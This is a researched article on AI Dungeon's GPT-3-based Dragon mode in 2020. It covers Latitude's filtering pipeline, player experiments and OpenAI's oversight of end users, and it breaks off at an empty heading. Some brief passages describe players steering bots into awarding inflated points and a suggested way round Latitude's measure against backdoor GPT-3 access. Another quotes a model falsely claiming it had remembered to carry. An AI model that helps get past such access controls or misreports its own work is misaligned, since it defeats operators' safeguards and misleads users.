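# AI Dungeon's Dragon model and early commercial access to GPT-3

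## How a text game came to sell access to GPT-3

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game from Latitude, a startup in Utah. The player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. In July 2020 Latitude added a paid mode called Dragon, which ran on a version of GPT-3, then the newest and largest language model from OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory. At that time only applicants whom OpenAI had approved could use GPT-3 directly. Latitude had been approved, and its players needed only a subscription to the game. Some people used the game to get access to GPT-3 rather than to play, and Latitude had already built in a measure against this. The episode is an early example of the difficulty that arises when a developer sells a model through other companies' products and the people using it are those companies' customers.

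### GPT-3 and the API

A language model is a program that continues text. In training, it processes a huge collection of documents and adjusts internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well what comes next. It works in units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. To write, it predicts one token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the result. The same procedure continues a list of ingredients with a recipe, or a sentence about drawing a sword with a sword fight.

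OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many, and was trained on far more data.

The two models also reached the public by different routes. OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then published it in November 2019 for anyone to download. It kept GPT-3 on its own computers and, on 11 June 2020, opened an application programming interface (API) that let customers' software send text to the model and get a continuation back. OpenAI called this first period a private beta. VentureBeat reported on launch day that the service would be free for two months and open only to qualified customers.

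OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of a download. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few firms except big ones could have used a download, whereas an API would make them available to smaller firms. OpenAI could also respond to misuse, because a company can end a customer's access to an API but can't take back a model that has been downloaded. The announcement was updated in September 2020, but VentureBeat quoted the passage on misuse and reported the other two reasons on launch day.

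Revenue mattered a good deal to OpenAI. It had begun as a nonprofit and had set up a for-profit arm only the year before, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, justified by the size of its computing bills, according to Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. The argument from running costs is weaker than those from revenue and control over misuse. It explains why a small firm would want to rent GPT-3, but not why OpenAI would keep the model from those who could run it themselves, since OpenAI could have both rented it out and released it. Revenue and control do depend on OpenAI keeping the model to itself. They also conflict somewhat, since the customers who bring in the most money are likely to be those with many users of their own, whom OpenAI has not vetted.

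### From a downloaded model to a rented one

Nick Walton wrote the first AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019, while a student at Brigham Young University. He had recently taken up Dungeons & Dragons, in which a human referee can improvise a response to anything a player tries, and he wanted a computer that could do the same. According to *2019*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, this version ran on the smallest GPT-2 model, which had 117 million parameters. It offered a menu of actions, most of them nonsense, and drew a few thousand players.

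When the full GPT-2 came out in November, Walton put it into the game, replaced the menu with a box for free text, and fine-tuned the model on interactive stories from the website ChooseYourStory. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts, to suit it to one use. It shifts the model towards the style of those texts without erasing what it learned before. Players soon noticed that the model had kept its earlier knowledge, since they could open with an interview with Mahatma Gandhi and the game would continue it.

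Walton released this version in December 2019. It had 100,000 players within a week, a million by February and 1.5 million by June 2020. At first, players ran the game through Google Colab, a service that provides computing power. Every new session copied five gigabytes of model data from the host's server, which cost 30 or 40 cents. The bill, paid by a laboratory at Walton's university, reached $50,000 in three days, and Walton took the game offline. Within days, he and a group of fans had moved the model to a peer-to-peer network, where players could download it from each other and run it on their own machines. He then founded Latitude with his brother Alan to build a commercial version.

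That rescue was possible because Walton had his own copy of the model. He and every player could alter it, copy it and give it away without OpenAI's approval. The practical limit was hardware. In TechBuzz News' *A Wizard, a Gamer, and a Robot Walk Into A Tavern*, Alan Walton, by then Latitude's chief technology officer, said the GPT-2 game needed at least a top-end graphics card, which fewer than one in a hundred desktop users owned. He said GPT-3 needed a data-centre cluster even for a single player. The same cluster can serve many players in turn. VentureBeat gave an estimate of more than 350 gigabytes for GPT-3's memory requirement, about seventy times the size of the file that had run up the bill in December.

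A developer who rents gets a much stronger model without buying any of that hardware, but gives up control. The provider receives the text of every request, sets the price, and can refuse service or change the model underneath the product. OpenAI presented its constant upgrades as an advantage of the API when it announced the service. Even the developer's own adaptations depend on the provider. In 2026, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which is now closed to new users. Customers' existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the models beneath them, whereas anyone with a saved copy of Walton's 2019 model can keep running it.

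### The Dragon launch

Walton announced Dragon on 14 July 2020, in a post on the AI Dungeon blog. Latitude had spent several weeks working with OpenAI. It had fine-tuned the model on data from the game, gathered feedback from players, and run A/B tests, which compare results from different versions of a product given to different groups of users. Premium subscribers could switch Dragon on immediately, while everyone else had a weaker model called Griffin. The post accurately described Dragon as "a GPT-3 based model", but Walton (2020) disclosed some weeks later that GPT-2 still produced a very small part of the output.

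50 Years of Text Games dates the launch to June, but Mind Matters (2020) quoted the announcement in July as one Walton had "just" made, and the post itself leaves little doubt about the later date. The June date probably refers to the tests. On 11 June, Vanian named Latitude among the companies already trying out the API. Walton told Publishers Weekly that during testing players could tell very clearly when Latitude had moved them to GPT-3, and that many offered to pay for it.

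Walton's post gives no figures from the A/B tests to show how much better the new model was, and he acknowledged that his sample story might be "slightly cherry picked". The outside evidence is anecdotal but also suggests an improvement. Janelle Shane, an AI researcher and author, had tested the GPT-2 game by playing as a goose. She tried again in July 2020 and told Publishers Weekly that the game was now much better at keeping track of her wings and beak, although some responses were "downright offensive".

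Sotala (2020), in *GPT-3 space opera*, described earlier versions of the game as amusing but very quickly incoherent. With Dragon, Sotala wrote an opening about an imperial starfleet and then played a suspicious prince, checking a marine captain's story against the ship's computer. The computer's replies matched the captain's account of the ship's name and the kind of mission it was on. Sotala intervened only to trim the ends of a few replies and to ask for more text. Dragon interested people who had no wish to play because a game that can stay coherent through such a long exchange can do more than tell stories.

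Dragon was one of the first consumer products on the API. Writers sometimes call it the first, but that is uncertain. VentureBeat's list of companies that piloted the API before launch includes Replika, which makes a companion chatbot, and Quizlet, which makes study tools, and both sell to the general public. The list doesn't show whether either company released GPT-3's output to customers before Dragon did.

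Latitude was certainly among the early users of OpenAI's API. TechCrunch's launch-day report, which survives as an IPS News repost titled *OpenAI makes an all-purpose API for its text-based AI capabilities*, used AI Dungeon as an example of what the API could do, a month before Dragon went on sale. A year later, WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* reported that OpenAI had given Latitude early access and featured the game in its marketing.

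### What players paid, and what Latitude may have paid

Accounts of Dragon give its price as either $5 or $10 a month. The lower figure fits the subscription Latitude sold before Dragon existed, which included hosting multiplayer games and cost $4.99 in April 2020, according to GamingOnLinux. By the end of August, Publishers Weekly gave the price of playing with GPT-3 as $10. Latitude must have raised the price or added a more expensive plan in between, but it is uncertain whether a subscriber on 14 July paid $5 or $10.

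The price hardly mattered to a curious outsider because, as Sotala noted, the first week of premium was free. Applying to OpenAI for access was much slower. By September its academic access programme alone had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI was starting with a very limited number of researchers.

Latitude's help page *Why is the Dragon model only available to Premium users?* explains that the company charged for Dragon because the model was expensive to run, requiring billions of calculations for every word. However, the page has a 2023 copyright line, and the name Dragon was later moved from GPT-3 to a 17-billion-parameter model from AI21, according to AI Dungeon's *What is Dragon?* The help page is therefore weak evidence about costs in 2020.

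OpenAI's own prices, which took effect on 1 October 2020, are a better guide. The press learned of them from a Reddit post by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher with access to the beta. The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* lists two paid plans, at $100 a month for 2 million tokens and $400 a month for 10 million. These work out at 5 and 4 cents per thousand tokens. Each further thousand cost 8 cents on the $100 plan and 6 cents on the $400 plan. Larger customers had to negotiate.

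Walton said that Dragon processed about the last thousand tokens of the story with each action. OpenAI charged for both input and output, so once a story reached that length, each action used a little over a thousand tokens. By a rough calculation, that would have cost at least 4 cents at the cheapest published rate. A $10 monthly subscription would have covered fewer than 250 such actions, before any other expense, and the sample story in Walton's launch post ran to hundreds of actions. At list prices, Latitude would have lost money on the players who used Dragon most.

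Latitude probably did not pay list prices. A game with more than a million monthly users would have been among the customers who negotiated, and the API was still free when Dragon launched. Still, cost seems to have been a serious problem for the company. Gwern, in *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, called the expense of GPT-3 "a near-fatal problem for Latitude", an outsider's judgement that fits the arithmetic. The GPT-2 bill that nearly ended the game in December 2019 came from copying a file, a job fans could take over. GPT-3 was rented, so it cost money every time a player entered text, and only the company or its subscribers could pay.

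The contract between Latitude and OpenAI is not public. The rate per token and any minimum payment are unknown, as is whether Latitude paid anything during the free months. OpenAI may have given early access partly in return for publicity for the API, but no source confirms this. It is also not known what OpenAI asked of Latitude in July 2020 concerning the players. The general conditions that OpenAI later published for approving products show its concerns by September, but it may not have raised the same ones with Latitude in July.

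## What stood between a player's text and GPT-3

When someone played Dragon, Latitude's software decided what text GPT-3 received, restricted what the model could write, and edited the result. Nick Walton explained much of this in a Twitter thread on 2 August 2020, nineteen days after the launch. He had noticed people using the game to test GPT-3 and warned them that it was "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general". One reason he gave was that when a player wrote the opening of a story, GPT-2 wrote the first passage that came back. This was an unwelcome surprise to at least one subscriber.

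Walton answered most questions in a sentence or two, so the thread gives the steps in little detail. Further detail here comes from the public code of the GPT-2 game and a Latitude help page about later models, which has a 2023 copyright line. Neither describes Dragon, but the basic sequence seems to have changed little.

### From the keyboard to the reply

A turn began when the player typed an action, a line of speech or a piece of narration. Harris (2020), who interviewed Walton that January, reports in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2* that the GPT-2 game then put the input into the second person, so that "I open the door" would become "You open the door". Dragon very likely kept this step.

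The game next assembled the text to send, which had to include the story again on every turn because GPT-3 keeps no record of earlier requests. The model could handle 2,048 tokens at once, including the continuation, but Latitude sent only about 1,000. Older parts of the story had no effect on the reply unless the game put them back in. *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* (Mitchell, 2022) describes two tools for doing so. Players could pin particular facts, and they could write "world info" about the setting, which the game added to the model's input.

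Someone in the thread asked Walton whether Latitude also added its own text before or around the player's. He answered the rest of the question but not that part, so it is unclear how much of the 1,000 tokens came from Latitude.

He also gave no reason for the limit. Cost is a plausible reason, since filling all 2,048 tokens would have roughly doubled the price of each turn at OpenAI's list rates. When someone tested GPT-3 with a long document or a long series of worked examples, the limit cut off the beginning before the text reached the model.

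GPT-3 then wrote its continuation. For each token, a language model gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Latitude had disabled certain tokens, either to improve the output or to make it safer. If the model gives "sword" a probability of 50%, "knife" 30% and "pistol" 20%, disabling "pistol" raises the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%. The player can't tell from the reply that "pistol" was ever possible. Tokens are often only parts of words, so disabling one can also make harmless words that contain it less likely. Walton did not say which tokens Latitude had disabled.

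The GPT-2 game had a cruder filter that worked on finished text. Hua and Raley (2023), in *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, found that it replaced 114 listed profanities with asterisks unless the player switched it off. Players could see from the asterisks that a word had been removed. Disabled tokens left no such mark, so a tester who noticed that Dragon never used some word could not tell whether GPT-3 was unlikely to produce it or Latitude had blocked it.

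Walton also mentioned "parameters optimized for our use case", by which he must have meant settings such as temperature, which controls how random token choice is. Stories benefit from an occasional unlikely word, so they suit a higher temperature than arithmetic, where one unlikely digit makes the answer wrong. He had told Harris that GPT-2 was especially repetitive at low temperatures, which would have been a reason to set Dragon's fairly high, but he did not give the value used.

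Finally, the game trimmed the reply. A model that stops after a fixed number of tokens often stops in mid-sentence, and the game deleted the fragment. The later help page, AI Dungeon's *How are AI responses generated?*, adds that Latitude's server ranks several candidate replies, returns the best and often keeps the others in case the player asks for a retry. Walton's thread does not mention ranking, so Dragon's replies may not have been ranked in 2020. Players could also edit a reply, undo it or ask for another, as Mitchell describes, so a transcript posted online might show the best of many attempts, with the player's corrections included.

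### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning changed the model itself, so it could affect every passage Dragon wrote. Walton described the training material as "AI Dungeon data" in AI Dungeon's launch post, *Dragon Model Upgrade*, and as text adventures in the thread. Latitude may have used records of play, the ChooseYourStory material from the GPT-2 game, or both.

The clearest sign of fine-tuning in the game's output was a set of recurring names. Count Grey, Kyros and creatures called svelks kept appearing in unrelated adventures, often enough to become a joke that Latitude itself acknowledged. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, traces them to the choose-your-own-adventure stories used for fine-tuning. A wiki is weak evidence, but a later re-creation of the game's early model provides some support. The re-creation, offered by the model-hosting service Featherless, was trained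 on the text file from the original AI Dungeon 2 release. Its description lists recurring names, places, gods and species among its deliberate flaws. Training on that file therefore seems to be enough to produce the names. How often they appeared in Dragon is less certain, because its training data may have been different.

The preference for "you" also came from the stories. Latitude later added more third-person writing when it fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly released model, presumably because players wanted stories that earlier versions handled badly. Even with one recent model, AI Dungeon's current help pages advise players not to call a character the "protagonist", because the word can trigger the model's second-person training.

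The game also tended to turn everything into a story, which made it harder to test with factual questions. Publishers Weekly printed a session in which the player was a journalist writing about AI. When the journalist wrote the first sentence of the article, the game described a dark, musty room with a candle on a dusty desk. The editor then decided to turn the article into a book, and the journalist became famous. Fine-tuning on adventures would produce this sort of drift, but so might the session's opening words, "You are a journalist", which any language model might continue as fiction. It is also unclear whether Dragon or the free model wrote the game's replies.

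Input can change GPT-3's behaviour a good deal without further training. AI Dungeon's 2021 post *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities* describes bots that commented on players' moves and awarded points. Latitude made each bot by placing a few sample moves, comments and scores before the player's latest move and letting GPT-3 continue the pattern. SantaBot was meant to reward Christmas cheer, but its first samples only deducted points, and it was harsh to everyone. It became less judgmental after Latitude added samples of good deeds, such as feeding orphans, which earned two points. As a safety measure, Latitude also wrote samples that responded to sexual content with a comment but no score. When GPT-3 copied this pattern, the software rejected the reply as incorrectly formatted before it reached the other filters.

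The bots are evidence about prompting rather than fine-tuning, but they show why it was hard to trace anything in a Dragon story to one cause. An odd plot turn could come from GPT-3's original training, the stories Latitude used for fine-tuning, or something the player had typed five turns earlier.

### GPT-2 and the custom prompt

Most players began with a prepared setting, such as fantasy or cyberpunk, but they could also write a custom prompt. This gave them much more control over what the model received, so it was the obvious way to try to use GPT-3 for something else, such as answering a question or finishing an essay. Latitude had GPT-2 write the first response to a custom prompt, which Walton said was "to prevent backdoor access to the OpenAI API".

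An invented story about a lighthouse shows how this worked over three turns.

| Turn | The player writes | The continuation | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You keep the lighthouse on a small island. The supply boat is three days late." | GPT-2: "You climb the stairs and light the lamp." | The player's opening |
| 2 | "You ring the fog bell." | GPT-3: "A voice answers from the water, much closer than it should be." | The opening, GPT-2's sentence and the line about the bell |
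| 3 | "You take a lantern down to the rocks." | GPT-3: "The supply boat is there, upright and dry, with nobody aboard." | The whole story so far |

From the second turn on, GPT-3's input included the player's opening and GPT-2's sentence. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, so a clumsy sentence from GPT-2 could lower the quality of what followed. The opening and GPT-2's sentence would eventually drop out of the input, after about a dozen turns if each turn added 80 tokens.

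Using GPT-2 for the first passage of each story barely affected ordinary players, and it worked well against people who used the game as a substitute for the API, sending many unrelated prompts and wanting one answer to each. All of those answers would have come from GPT-2. The measure did little to stop anyone who stayed for a second turn, when GPT-3 took over with the player's words still in its input.

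Judging by Latitude's bots, a player's words could strongly influence the model's output. Players found that if they kept writing that they had received 100,000 points, the bots would eventually award them 100,000 points, even though the input also contained Latitude's own samples. Latitude responded by capping each award at 20 points. In the main game, the player's text made up a large part of the story, and a custom prompt let the player set the subject from the start.

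The fine-tuning, disabled tokens, shortened input and trimming applied on every turn, so they did the most to separate players from GPT-3. Latitude seems to have adopted them mainly to make the game better, safer or cheaper, and Walton mentioned side-door use only in connection with GPT-2.

The GPT-2 measure also misled people trying to evaluate GPT-3. Until Walton's thread, anyone who judged GPT-3 by Dragon's reply to a single custom prompt was judging the much smaller GPT-2 and had no way of knowing it. This affected an experiment on how Dragon answered ethical questions, which compared a conversation built up over several turns with the same text pasted in at once. A refusal or an error message would have blocked access to GPT-3 just as well without misleading anyone, but it would also have made the custom prompt useless to people who only wanted to play.

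### The complaint about disclosure

Replying to Walton, one subscriber said Walton had written "a whole blog post" about using GPT-3 in Dragon. The subscriber had bought the premium version specifically to get GPT-3, and asked where Walton had earlier disclosed the use of GPT-2. Walton answered that GPT-2 handled "an extremely small number of requests" and that "basically the entire game runs on GPT-3", but he did not point to any earlier disclosure.

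That was a good answer for people who played the game. In a story with 200 actions that began with a custom prompt, GPT-2 would have written one passage out of 201. But someone who entered ten custom prompts and read only the first reply to each would have seen nothing from GPT-3. The thread does not show which kind of user the subscriber was. The launch post did not mention GPT-2, so a reader who wanted to try GPT-3 would have had no reason to suspect that the older model was involved.

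Another person replied urging Walton to state the arrangement explicitly, because they were seeing more demonstrations of GPT-3 from AI Dungeon than from the official API. This was one person's impression, but if it was right, the game was shaping GPT-3's reputation in the summer of 2020 more than OpenAI's own service was. Walton agreed and promised to add an explanation "to reduce confusion", but it is unclear whether he did. By 2023, Latitude was at least publishing a step-by-step account of how the game produced its replies.

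One person thanked Walton for being open and said the results were already amazing, so GPT-3 itself could be even more powerful. That inference was sound for the first reply to a custom prompt, but for later turns it depended on the task. Latitude had fine-tuned Dragon to tell adventure stories, and GPT-3 might well have been worse at them without that training. GPT-3 would probably have handled a factual question or a long document better without Latitude's changes.

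Dragon's subscribers did use GPT-3 extensively, but in a version that Latitude had retrained and surrounded with its own software. "Raw GPT-3" is therefore the wrong description of what they received. The term suggests the model as OpenAI trained it, continuing exactly the text that the user supplies, which is roughly what approved customers could get from the API. A bad result in the game showed very little about GPT-3, but a good one was reasonable evidence that a system built on GPT-3 could produce it, provided that it came after the first reply and the player had not edited it.

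## What people did with GPT-3 through the game

The artist Derek Au used AI Dungeon to ask GPT-3 about art and ceramics while waiting for access to OpenAI's API, and published the results under the title *GPT-3*. When Au asked what kind of art to make, the model wrote a conversation in which two friends decide to sculpt a plate, because a plate holds the food that gives them energy to sculpt more. In another story, everything Au put in the kiln disappeared. When Au asked why, the game only made another pot disappear. A white-glazed pot then shattered, and the game added: "The rest of your days are spent as an accountant."

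Latitude could hardly have told these sessions from ordinary play. Au had a different purpose but typed speech and actions as any player would, and the game generated stories in response.

Other people treated the game like a quiz. In *GPT3 (AI Dungeon) on the Titanic* (27 July 2020), a user called skybrian began with a list of questions and correct answers, including who was president in 1982, what "jongleur" means and what 2 plus 3 is. After several such pairs, a language model is likely to answer the next question instead of telling a story. Researchers call this technique few-shot prompting.

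It is unknown how many people used Dragon this way, but they did so openly. In August, a commenter in the thread *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020) on the community site MetaFilter recommended the game's premium version to anyone who wanted to experiment with GPT-3. Walton had already warned that the game was a poor test of the model.

### Summing a list

In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Zach Robertson (2020) tried to get GPT-3 to do a harder task, adding up a list of numbers recursively. This means removing the first number, adding it to a running total, and repeating the process with the rest of the list. Robertson posted the dialogue on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

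Robertson first asked the model for a method. Its plan started by taking an item from an empty list. After some questioning, it generated a reply that this would crash, then a second plan that was also muddled. Robertson eventually split the work between two sessions of the game, one to separate the first number from the rest of the list and the other to do the addition. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the running totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, all correct, after two retries.

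The model often got larger sums wrong. Robertson pointed out that it had forgotten to carry when adding 455 and 38. It answered 483, which is ten too low, and wrote, "I remembered to carry this time!" It got two later sums right and then gave 1241 as the answer to 115 plus 23.

The demonstration was real but modest, because Robertson steered the model towards the method, moved numbers between the sessions and corrected mistakes. One commenter expected the most impressive GPT-3 demonstrations to be those that best hid how much the human had done, but thought this was only slightly true of Robertson's.

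Others had trouble getting similar results. One reader switched on Dragon, pasted Robertson's opening question as a custom prompt, and got back a suggestion to use a function called "recursive_sum()". Going by Walton's later explanation, GPT-2 wrote that reply. But GPT-2's opening reply can't have been the whole problem, because the same reader found that replies became more confused as the session went on. After a request to translate something into French or Romanian, the game would randomly translate later prompts.

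Robertson advised the reader not to give up after the first response. The advice was more useful than Robertson could have known, because the game switched to GPT-3 with the second response. Another commenter's method was to supply about four examples, then ask three more questions and retry each until the answer was good. The commenter found this much better than supplying everything at the start. The extra examples probably helped, but the change of model would have helped too.

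### The two buttons

The same hidden change of model spoiled a more careful experiment. In *The “AI Dungeons” Dragon Model is heavily path dependent* (2020), Rafael Harth tried to find out how often GPT-3 gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Harth apparently ran the tests between Dragon's launch on 14 July and Walton's thread on 2 August.

Harth wrote an interview with Amalia Torres, an invented philanthropist and utilitarian. The interviewer asks her whether to murder someone for no reason and whether to save a drowning child. The test question is whether the interviewer should press button A, which kills ten random people, or button B, which saves ten random children from malaria.

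Harth reached this question in two ways. In one, Harth entered the interview turn by turn and let the game write Amalia's two earlier answers. In the other, Harth pasted in the same finished conversation as a single custom prompt. Harth collected ten replies each way, then repeated the experiment with a new conversation. In the first run, Harth had retried the earlier answers until they were good. In the second, Harth accepted the first ones, and Amalia advised against saving the child.

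| Run | How Harth entered the conversation | Favoured button B | Favoured button A | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Turn by turn | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| First | Pasted in at once | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | Turn by turn | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | Pasted in at once | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The second row includes replies such as "The one that saves more lives", which point to B without naming it. Harth published the last ten replies without counting them, and a stricter or looser reader could change that row's count by one. The totals don't show how strange some answers were. In the first run, two replies to the pasted conversation recommended pressing both buttons, and in the second, one suggested killing all the children.

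Harth concluded that Dragon was "path dependent", meaning that its replies depended on how a conversation had reached a certain point as well as on its words. This surprised Harth, who had correctly assumed that a language model predicts each word from the words before it, no matter who wrote them. A commenter, Andy Jones, suspected that Latitude wrapped each input in extra text, so a pasted conversation would reach the model in a different form. Another commenter then found the explanation in Walton's thread, which showed that Harth had unknowingly compared two models. GPT-2 had written every reply to the pasted conversations, because each reply was the first output of a custom prompt, and GPT-3 had written the replies to the other conversations.

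Ten replies are too few to measure how often either model chose well. If both had chosen button B 60% of the time, a gap of two or more, like the one in the first run, would have appeared by chance about half the time. Seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

However, ten replies per set can be enough to show that two sets differ in kind. In the second run, all ten replies to the pasted conversation opened with "(Sigh)" or "Oh", and none of the other ten did, which would almost never happen by chance. Harth was therefore right that something had changed. A thousand replies per set would have made Harth more confident of the difference but would not have revealed its cause.

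The earlier answers may also have influenced GPT-3's choice. GPT-3 never favoured button A after the good answers that Harth had selected, but did so three times in ten after the poor ones. A language model's output normally depends on the preceding text, though the numbers are again small.

Harth mentioned another LessWrong user who had suspected that custom prompts went to GPT-2 and believed that a player could avoid this by choosing a prepared setting and rewriting its opening. If that worked, players could bypass Latitude's measure against using the game to get general access to GPT-3.

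Before the explanation emerged, Harth had already decided that Dragon could show that GPT-3 was capable of a task, but not how often it succeeded. Gwern (2020) had made the general point in a tweet on 17 July: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed at a task, Gwern could usually find a prompt and settings that worked.

### Selected transcripts

Harth published all forty replies from the two runs, but many players retried dull replies and shared only their best sessions, and readers passed on the best of those. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a LessWrong user worried that people were having too much fun to notice how easily they could fool themselves. If one reply in ten is good, a player who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one good reply, and readers may see only that one.

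A commenter who reported retries and success rates observed that telling readers only 30% of the answers were correct affects them less than reading the 70% that were wrong.

Another commenter thought bad prompts and settings caused more errors than selection did. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next token. If that leads to a wrong answer, the model will repeat it every time, even if a higher temperature and a ranking of several replies would nearly always produce the right one. Critics could then share the failure as proof that GPT-3 was stupid. The commenter also complained that some AI Dungeon users had not chosen the right model but still called the results GPT-3.

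API customers also picked their favourite results and wrote bad prompts, but they could choose their own settings and usually knew which model they were using. Dragon's players often didn't know which model they were using, so even their honest reports about GPT-3 could be wrong. Retries made GPT-3 look better than it was, while replies from GPT-2 made it look worse, and there is no reason to think the two effects cancelled out.

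It is hard to establish how much this influenced opinion. In July 2020 the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2020) published a letter from a reader who could imagine future textbooks dating the first preliminary artificial general intelligence to 2020 or 2021. The reader had previously expected it in 20 to 50 years. The reader cited several GPT-3 users, one of whom had mentioned Dragon, but also relied on how quickly OpenAI's models had grown, so the game was at most part of the reason for the change of view.

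### Arithmetic in character

Players also found that GPT-3 did better at multiplication and similar problems when they wrote a scene in which a character explained the solution one step at a time. When they asked for an answer directly, the model did poorly, as OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had reported. OpenAI had not reported the improvement, and *NN Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021) dates its discovery to July 2020.

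Some of these scenes appeared on the video games board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a thread in which players talked to Holo, a wolf deity from the Japanese series *Spice and Wolf*, and a screenshot in which they had Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, do arithmetic. Among the directory's early examples, the first with exact dates are two Twitter posts from 17 July, three days after Dragon's launch.

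Multiplying 27 by 14 shows why the method helps. A model that answers at once has to produce 378 without writing down any intermediate steps. If a character first writes that 20 times 14 is 280 and 7 times 14 is 98, both results become part of the model's input, and it only has to add them. Gwern suggests that GPT-3 has to use its own output as working memory because it has no other. People rarely show their working in ordinary prose, so a model trained to imitate such prose will try to answer immediately unless the prompt steers it away from that, for example by having a teacher or a clever wolf explain the calculation.

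Gwern also calculates that if a problem has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *P*, and a single error ruins the answer, the chance of a correct answer is *Pⁿ*. For five steps, raising *P* from 90% to 99% raises that chance from 59% to 95%, so making each step slightly more reliable removes most of the failures. Gwern estimates that getting the same improvement by enlarging the model might require one more than ten times the size.

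The formula assumes that errors are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. It also assumes that writing out the steps makes each one more reliable, which depends on the working-memory argument. But it suggests why people made the discovery with GPT-3 and not with GPT-2. A small model makes so many mistakes at each step that writing out a longer solution helps little.

In a 2021 AI Dungeon post about its bots, Latitude reported that intermediate steps helped GPT-3 with understanding context as well as with sums. In one test of this, Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Carry", for example, means different things when a person carries camping gear and when sound carries over water. OpenAI's researchers had found that GPT-3 did no better than chance, which is 50%. Gwern's directory lists a 2020 experiment by Brockman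 that reached 69%.

### Who deserves the credit

Step-by-step prompting became far more important than anything else people did with Dragon. Google researchers published their paper on it in January 2022, eighteen months after players discovered it, and their name for it, chain-of-thought prompting, stuck. During 2025, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, most new language models began to work in steps without being asked. Whether they are really reasoning is still in dispute, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) explains. In Robertson's session, the model wrote that it had remembered to carry when it had not, which was an early reason for doubt.

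In April 2026 The Atlantic published Reisner's article *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Lara Translate's summary of the article, reports that Robertson, now a doctoral student at Stanford, presented the LessWrong post in September 2020 without realising its importance and later remembered little about it.

The players found that a trained model could do much better at arithmetic, without further training, if someone asked in the right way. The dates support their claim to have been among the first to notice this, but saying they invented the method goes too far. Gwern also credits early API users, and researchers had worked on related ideas before GPT-3 existed. Gwern's directory includes a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues on programs that learn to solve algebra problems and explain their solutions.

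It is much less clear that they influenced later research. Commenters debated this on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a LessWrong post linked to the AI safety company Conjecture. A defender of the post argued that the technique had stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, and that this had drastically slowed AI progress. One critic replied that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would try it, and that people in AI laboratories had discussed it many times. On this view, the technique spread when models became good enough to benefit from it. The defender answered that several sources traced the technique to AI Dungeon, and pointed to a Reddit comment by Gwern.

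Gwern's own history partly supports the critic. After July 2020, the research group EleutherAI and then several academic teams rediscovered the technique, one of them under the name "scratchpad". Since so many people found it separately, researchers would almost certainly have found it without the players. The API users who noticed it at about the same time hadn't needed the game either. But AI Dungeon did widen access. Within days of Dragon's launch, anonymous players whom OpenAI had not approved were experimenting with OpenAI's newest model.

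## How OpenAI governed the users of a customer's product

OpenAI had a contract with Latitude but not with Latitude's players, so it could control their use of GPT-3 only through Latitude. It could refuse to approve the product, ask for limits on what it did, expect Latitude to know its users, monitor the traffic, or end Latitude's access. In July 2020, OpenAI's published rules on misuse covered little beyond how it chose customers and the threat to cut them off.

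### From vetting customers to reviewing products

When OpenAI announced the API in June 2020, it promised to end access for "obviously harmful use-cases" such as harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). A blog's copy of the announcement, dated 31 July, includes an early version of the accompanying questions and answers. In that version, OpenAI added intentional deception to the list and said it expected to expand and refine the categories. It also said it had so far run the private beta with users it had "individually vetted", which reduced the odds of misuse.

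By then Dragon had been on sale for seventeen days. OpenAI had vetted Latitude, but anyone who started a free trial could use a version of the same model. The reassurance was therefore true of OpenAI's customers but not of their users. OpenAI may have written it in June, when the two groups were still largely the same.

The version of 18 September addressed this gap. OpenAI now described a production review that a product had to pass before going live. Reviewers asked whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the product was, how the developer planned to address misuse, and who the end users were. OpenAI also added "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users" as a ground for ending access. The July wording had put a developer's access at risk over a harmful use. A developer could now also lose access for giving its users too much freedom, even if it had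 no harmful purpose of its own.

OpenAI didn't explain the change, and no known source attributes it to AI Dungeon. Walton had publicly described the problem of "backdoor access" on 2 August. But OpenAI was also about to start charging for the API and had other products to consider, so it would have needed some kind of review even without AI Dungeon.

It is also unclear whether the new review applied to Dragon. OpenAI required it for "proposed applications", and Dragon had already been live for two months. Latitude spent weeks working with OpenAI before the launch, and that work may have included a similar review.

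OpenAI has since moved away from advance approval. By March 2022 it had ended the waiting list, and people in supported countries could sign up and get access quickly. Later that year it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. A developer could then launch a product like Dragon without waiting for OpenAI to review it.

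### Seven constraints and a text game

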